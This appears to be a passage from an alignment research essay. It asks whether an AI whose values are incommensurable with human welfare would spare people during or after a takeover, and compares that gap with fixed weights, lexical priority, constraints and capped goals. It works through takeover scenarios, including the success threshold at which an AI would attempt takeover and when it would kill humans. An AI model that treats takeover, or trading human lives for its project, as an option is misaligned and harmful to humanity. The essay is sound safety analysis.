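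Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, replied to Greenblatt in 2026 that the likely outcomes are either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than die as a by-product of industry. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, call the survival scenarios niche and consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely.

These writers disagree about how much an AI would care, what it would care about and how much it would give up by sparing people, but none of them appeals to incommensurability. Another commenter on Soares's post comes closest, suggesting that an AI trained on human culture may learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would not have the goal of creating people, but it would leave existing people alone. This is a constraint on what the AI may do to people, and it could hold even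 if the AI could compare every pair of options.

### Is the gap permissible?

Let h again be how well people fare and g be how far the AI's own project advances. Suppose the AI's weight on people ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. Such an AI can avoid sure losses and still compare risky options, so its preferences need not be irrational.

But a gap in preference does not prove a gap in value. If killing everyone to speed up a factory is worse than sparing them, an AI with no preference between the two is mistaken about value, like someone who can't decide between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. An AI that refuses to set an exchange rate between people and its project therefore needs a justification for refusing.

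Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows Berlin's pluralist view that human values have no common measure. On this view, we haven't found the correct weights because none exist. An AI that learned its values from people would then misrepresent those values if it settled on a single rate for trading them off.

Wang describes researchers who avoided setting such a rate for donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances helps the sickest patients in every region, but it adds transport time and risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, discarded any that another rule dominated, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

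Spizzirri thinks this only postpones the problem. When a system has to act, it must use an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking a person about every decision is impractical. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to use a gap to guide an AI's choices, but it doesn't show that the AI must have a hidden exchange rate. An AI that gives up 8 points of g to spare people acts like an agent with any weight above about 0.44. If it makes the opposite choice next time, no single weight explains both choices.

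Pluralism also gives more support to some AIs than to others. An AI devoted to scientific discovery could point out that people value discovery too, and have no agreed rate for trading it against lives. An AI would need a different argument if its main aim were an accident of training that nobody else valued.

An AI might appeal to loyalty instead, as Raz does when he treats refusing to put a price on companionship as part of being a companion. But an AI that thinks it disloyal to sacrifice people for its other goals has a reason to refuse every such trade. Loyalty therefore supports a constraint against these trades better than it supports incommensurability, which would leave the AI free to accept them.

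McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* warns that incommensurability may be an obstacle to alignment, and suggests building models that can recognise when values can't be compared. A commenter objected that every action carries some chance of trading one value for another, so an agent that took incommensurability seriously would be paralysed. But the agent can still act if it may choose any maximal option, meaning one that no alternative is better than. When two such options can't be compared, it may choose either.

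The same commenter argued that even a small probability that the values are commensurable should settle every choice, since incommensurability gives no reason to act either way. But an AI with a gap has reasons on both sides. Suppose it is 99% confident that every weight from 0.2 to 0.6 is acceptable and 1% confident that only 0.4 is correct. If it averages the two views, its range narrows only to 0.202–0.598, so nearly all of the gap remains.

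### Would it last?

Even a permissible gap in an AI's preferences could disappear. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), argues that agents with preferences face a pressure towards coherence because incoherent preferences can lead them to waste things they value. Grace's example is a creature that is indifferent about trading blue balls for a red one at any rate from ten to fifteen. If it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to develop a quite different desire.

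By the same reasoning, an AI with weights from 0.2 to 0.6 might settle on 0.4. Grace does not say how strong the pressure is, and thinks it may often be too weak to matter. The pressure can change an agent from within only if the agent can detect the problem, expects a loss large enough to care about, wants to avoid that loss and can alter its own preferences.

Bales gives further reasons for doubt. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies survive in ruthless markets. An agent also gains nothing from being immune to a form of exploitation that nobody attempts. It might do better to work on understanding the stock market than on making its preferences coherent, since others could exploit its ignorance of the market even if its preferences were coherent. Bales concludes that AI systems will probably move closer to maximising expected utility,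 but not all the way.

Bales also suggests that they may do so only in the situations they are most likely to meet. This could help a gap last, because an AI in training rarely has to choose between its project and everyone's survival. But it would also mean nobody had tested how the AI behaves when it faces that choice.

Another of Bales's arguments is less helpful. An AI with cyclic preferences may refuse to build a successor without them, because the successor would spend resources on things the AI does not want. An AI with a gap has no such reason to refuse a successor with a narrower range of weights, so even a small gain in simplicity might be enough reason for it to build one.

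Where in the range the AI settles matters to people. As the weight it gives them rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss in g at which it stops sparing them rises from 2.5 points to 15. Every weight in the range is acceptable by the AI's original standards, so reflection alone would not necessarily lead it to the highest. Training that rewards progress on the project would tend to favour the lowest, since an AI that gives people less weight gives up less progress to spare them.

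Chang's account of commitment does not remove this danger. If sparing people and advancing the project are on a par, the AI could permissibly commit itself to either. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots cannot create reasons by committing themselves, and Wang doubts that current AI agents have the necessary autonomy. If they are right, training or an arbitrary choice may still settle what an AI does when its reasons leave the matter open, and neither need favour people.

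Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect even a well-aimed concern for people to disappear once an AI starts to reflect and modify itself. The commenter who proposed respect for boundaries disagrees, arguing that an AI with humanlike norms would build them into its successors, even if this seemed to leave value unclaimed, because it would judge the successors by its own standards. This is a good reply if the AI already treats the norm as binding. It doesn't help if the AI merely has a gap in its preferences, because an AI with no preference between sparing people and killing them has no objection to a successor that kills them.

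### Would it protect people?

If sparing people adds 10 points to h but lowers the project's g by c points, the AI compares (10, 0) with (0, c), and the gap applies as it did to options A and B.

| How the AI relates people to its project | It must spare them when c is | It may do either when c is | It must sacrifice them when c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight of 0.05 | Below about 0.53 | About 0.53 | Above about 0.53 |
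| Weights from 0.2 to 0.6 | 2.5 or less | Between 2.5 and 15 | 15 or more |
| The same weights, plus a rule of keeping the existing state unless it prefers a change | Below 15 | Never | 15 or more |
| Weights from 0.2 to 1 | 2.5 or less | Above 2.5 | Never |
| Weights from 0.2 to 1, plus the same rule | Always | Never | Never |

The AI with a gap does better than the one with a weight of 0.05, but partly because its lowest weight is four times as high. Replacing a small weight with a gap could make people less safe. If the AI with a weight of 0.05 instead accepted every weight from 0.01 to 0.6, it would have to spare people only when c was about 0.1 or less. At higher values of c, it could sacrifice them without going against its preferences.

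Merely permitting an AI to spare people protects them especially poorly when the choice comes up repeatedly, because a single decision to kill them is irreversible. Suppose the AI unexpectedly faces ten choices in a row, where sparing people means giving up 8 points each time, and it decides each by tossing a coin. The probability that people survive all ten is 1 in 1,024. A policy of never taking anything worse than what it has turned down doesn't help, because killing people for 8 points is the same offer it refused before, and so no worse.

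Planning ahead can lead an AI to kill people it would otherwise spare. Suppose ten projects are coming, and for each the AI must either give up 2 points of g or kill everyone. If it takes the projects one at a time, each loss is below 2.5, so it spares people. But sparing them in all ten projects loses 20 points, which is more than 15, so an AI that plans for all ten prefers to kill them at the start. An AI with any fixed weight below one has the same problem if there are enough projects.

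The AI must also accept some risks to people. A 1% chance of killing everyone lowers h by 0.1 on average. The AI must refuse this risk if taking it gains 0.025 points of g or less, and must take it if the gain is 0.15 or more. Between these limits it may do either. Unless its weights run up to 1, a large enough gain always obliges it to take the risk.

How much protection people need depends on when the threat arises. Suppose the whole future is worth 1,000 points to the AI's project. If the AI has already taken over and sparing people takes a billionth of its resources, c is only a millionth of a point, and even the AI with a weight of 0.05 will spare them. During the takeover, though, people may resist. If leaving them alive lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, c is 10. The AI with a weight of 0.05 will then kill them, and the AI with the gap may do either. If the chance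 falls by two percentage points, c is 20 and both will kill them.

Greenblatt similarly expects that a tiny motivation would prevent many deaths from industrial expansion but few from the takeover itself. Levin expects people to fight back, which makes the danger from the takeover more important. A gap would make the most difference there, but it still wouldn't require the AI to spare anyone.

Incommensurability alone permits an AI to leave humans unharmed, and the rule of keeping the existing state can require it to, but the rule has two drawbacks. It is the same veto rule that makes an agent miss gains, so an AI that can revise itself has a reason to drop it. It also protects the existing state even when that state is harmful. If the AI's factories are already poisoning the air, closing them counts as the change, so under the rule they keep running unless the AI prefers to close them.

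If the weights run up to 1, the rule protects people no matter what else is lost, but it also forbids nearly every action, because almost anything the AI could do slightly raises the chance that someone will be harmed.

### Other ways to protect people

An AI that gave people lexical priority would spare them however much its project suffered. Its ranking of the two would have no gap that it could settle in the project's favor. Bales's discussion suggests that such an AI would be harder to exploit than it seems. If a stranger promised an infinite benefit for £100, the AI could consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

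Lexical priority would leave the project with almost no influence on the AI's choices, and it would also magnify any mistake in what the AI cared about. An AI that valued human safety above everything else might lock us up to reduce the risk of accidents. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI's care would probably be distorted, giving that care more weight could be worse than giving it less.

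A fixed constraint, such as never killing people, does not require the AI to maximise anything on our behalf, so it gives the AI no reason to lock us up. But the constraint has to specify how much risk is acceptable. If it forbids any risk, the AI can do almost nothing. If it allows each action a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, a million such actions with independent risks have about a 63% chance of doing so. The constraint therefore needs a limit on total risk, and people have to trust the AI to estimate that total honestly.

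A constraint could also leave people alive with very little. The commenter who expects AIs to respect boundaries accepts that humanity might get only a virtual world in a tiny corner of existence. Developers may also not want to rely on rigid rules. According to *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, Anthropic favours good values and judgement over strict rules in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, and hopes for "genuine care and ethical motivation". Judgement can handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it leaves more room for the AI to reason its way out of sparing people.

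Developers could instead try to give the AI a main goal that takes few resources to satisfy. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. Suppose the AI's project can be worth at most 12 points to it, and a contract guarantees it 11. If a successful takeover would bring 12 points and a failed one none, the AI should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 11/12, or about 92%.

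This protects people without requiring the AI to care about them. But the protection disappears once the AI is almost certain to win, and it depends on people being able to keep their side of the contract. The AI might even see people as a threat to its payment. An AI that already has nearly everything it wants may also have little reason to do useful work.

The last alternative is to accept that the AI may give its care for humans only a small weight, and to try to ensure that sparing people requires little sacrifice of its other goals. Greenblatt describes several ways this could fail. An impatient AI might be unwilling to wait even a month to spare people. AIs in an industrial race might each fear falling behind if they stopped to protect people. An AI with a vast number of projects might never get around to so small a priority.

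Keeping people alive may take a tiny share of the AI's resources but still a large absolute amount. If the future is worth a trillion points to the project, and every unit of resources counts equally, a billionth of those resources is worth 1,000 points. Both the AI with a weight of 0.05 and the one with weights from 0.2 to 0.6 would kill everyone to gain those points. Christiano's argument, which relies on that share being tiny, therefore works only if the AI is willing to devote a share of its resources to people however much it has, or if extra resources eventually stop mattering much to its other aims.

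A goal with a ceiling meets the second condition. Suppose the project can be worth at most 12 points and each extra unit of resources adds no more than the one before. Then the last billionth of the AI's resources is worth at most 12 billionths of a point, so a weight on people of little more than one in a billion is enough to save them. If sparing people instead lowers the chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point, the expected loss is at most 0.12 points, and any weight above about 1.2% is enough. With such a goal, a small but well-aimed weight would protect people in cases where a gap would only permit the AI to spare them.
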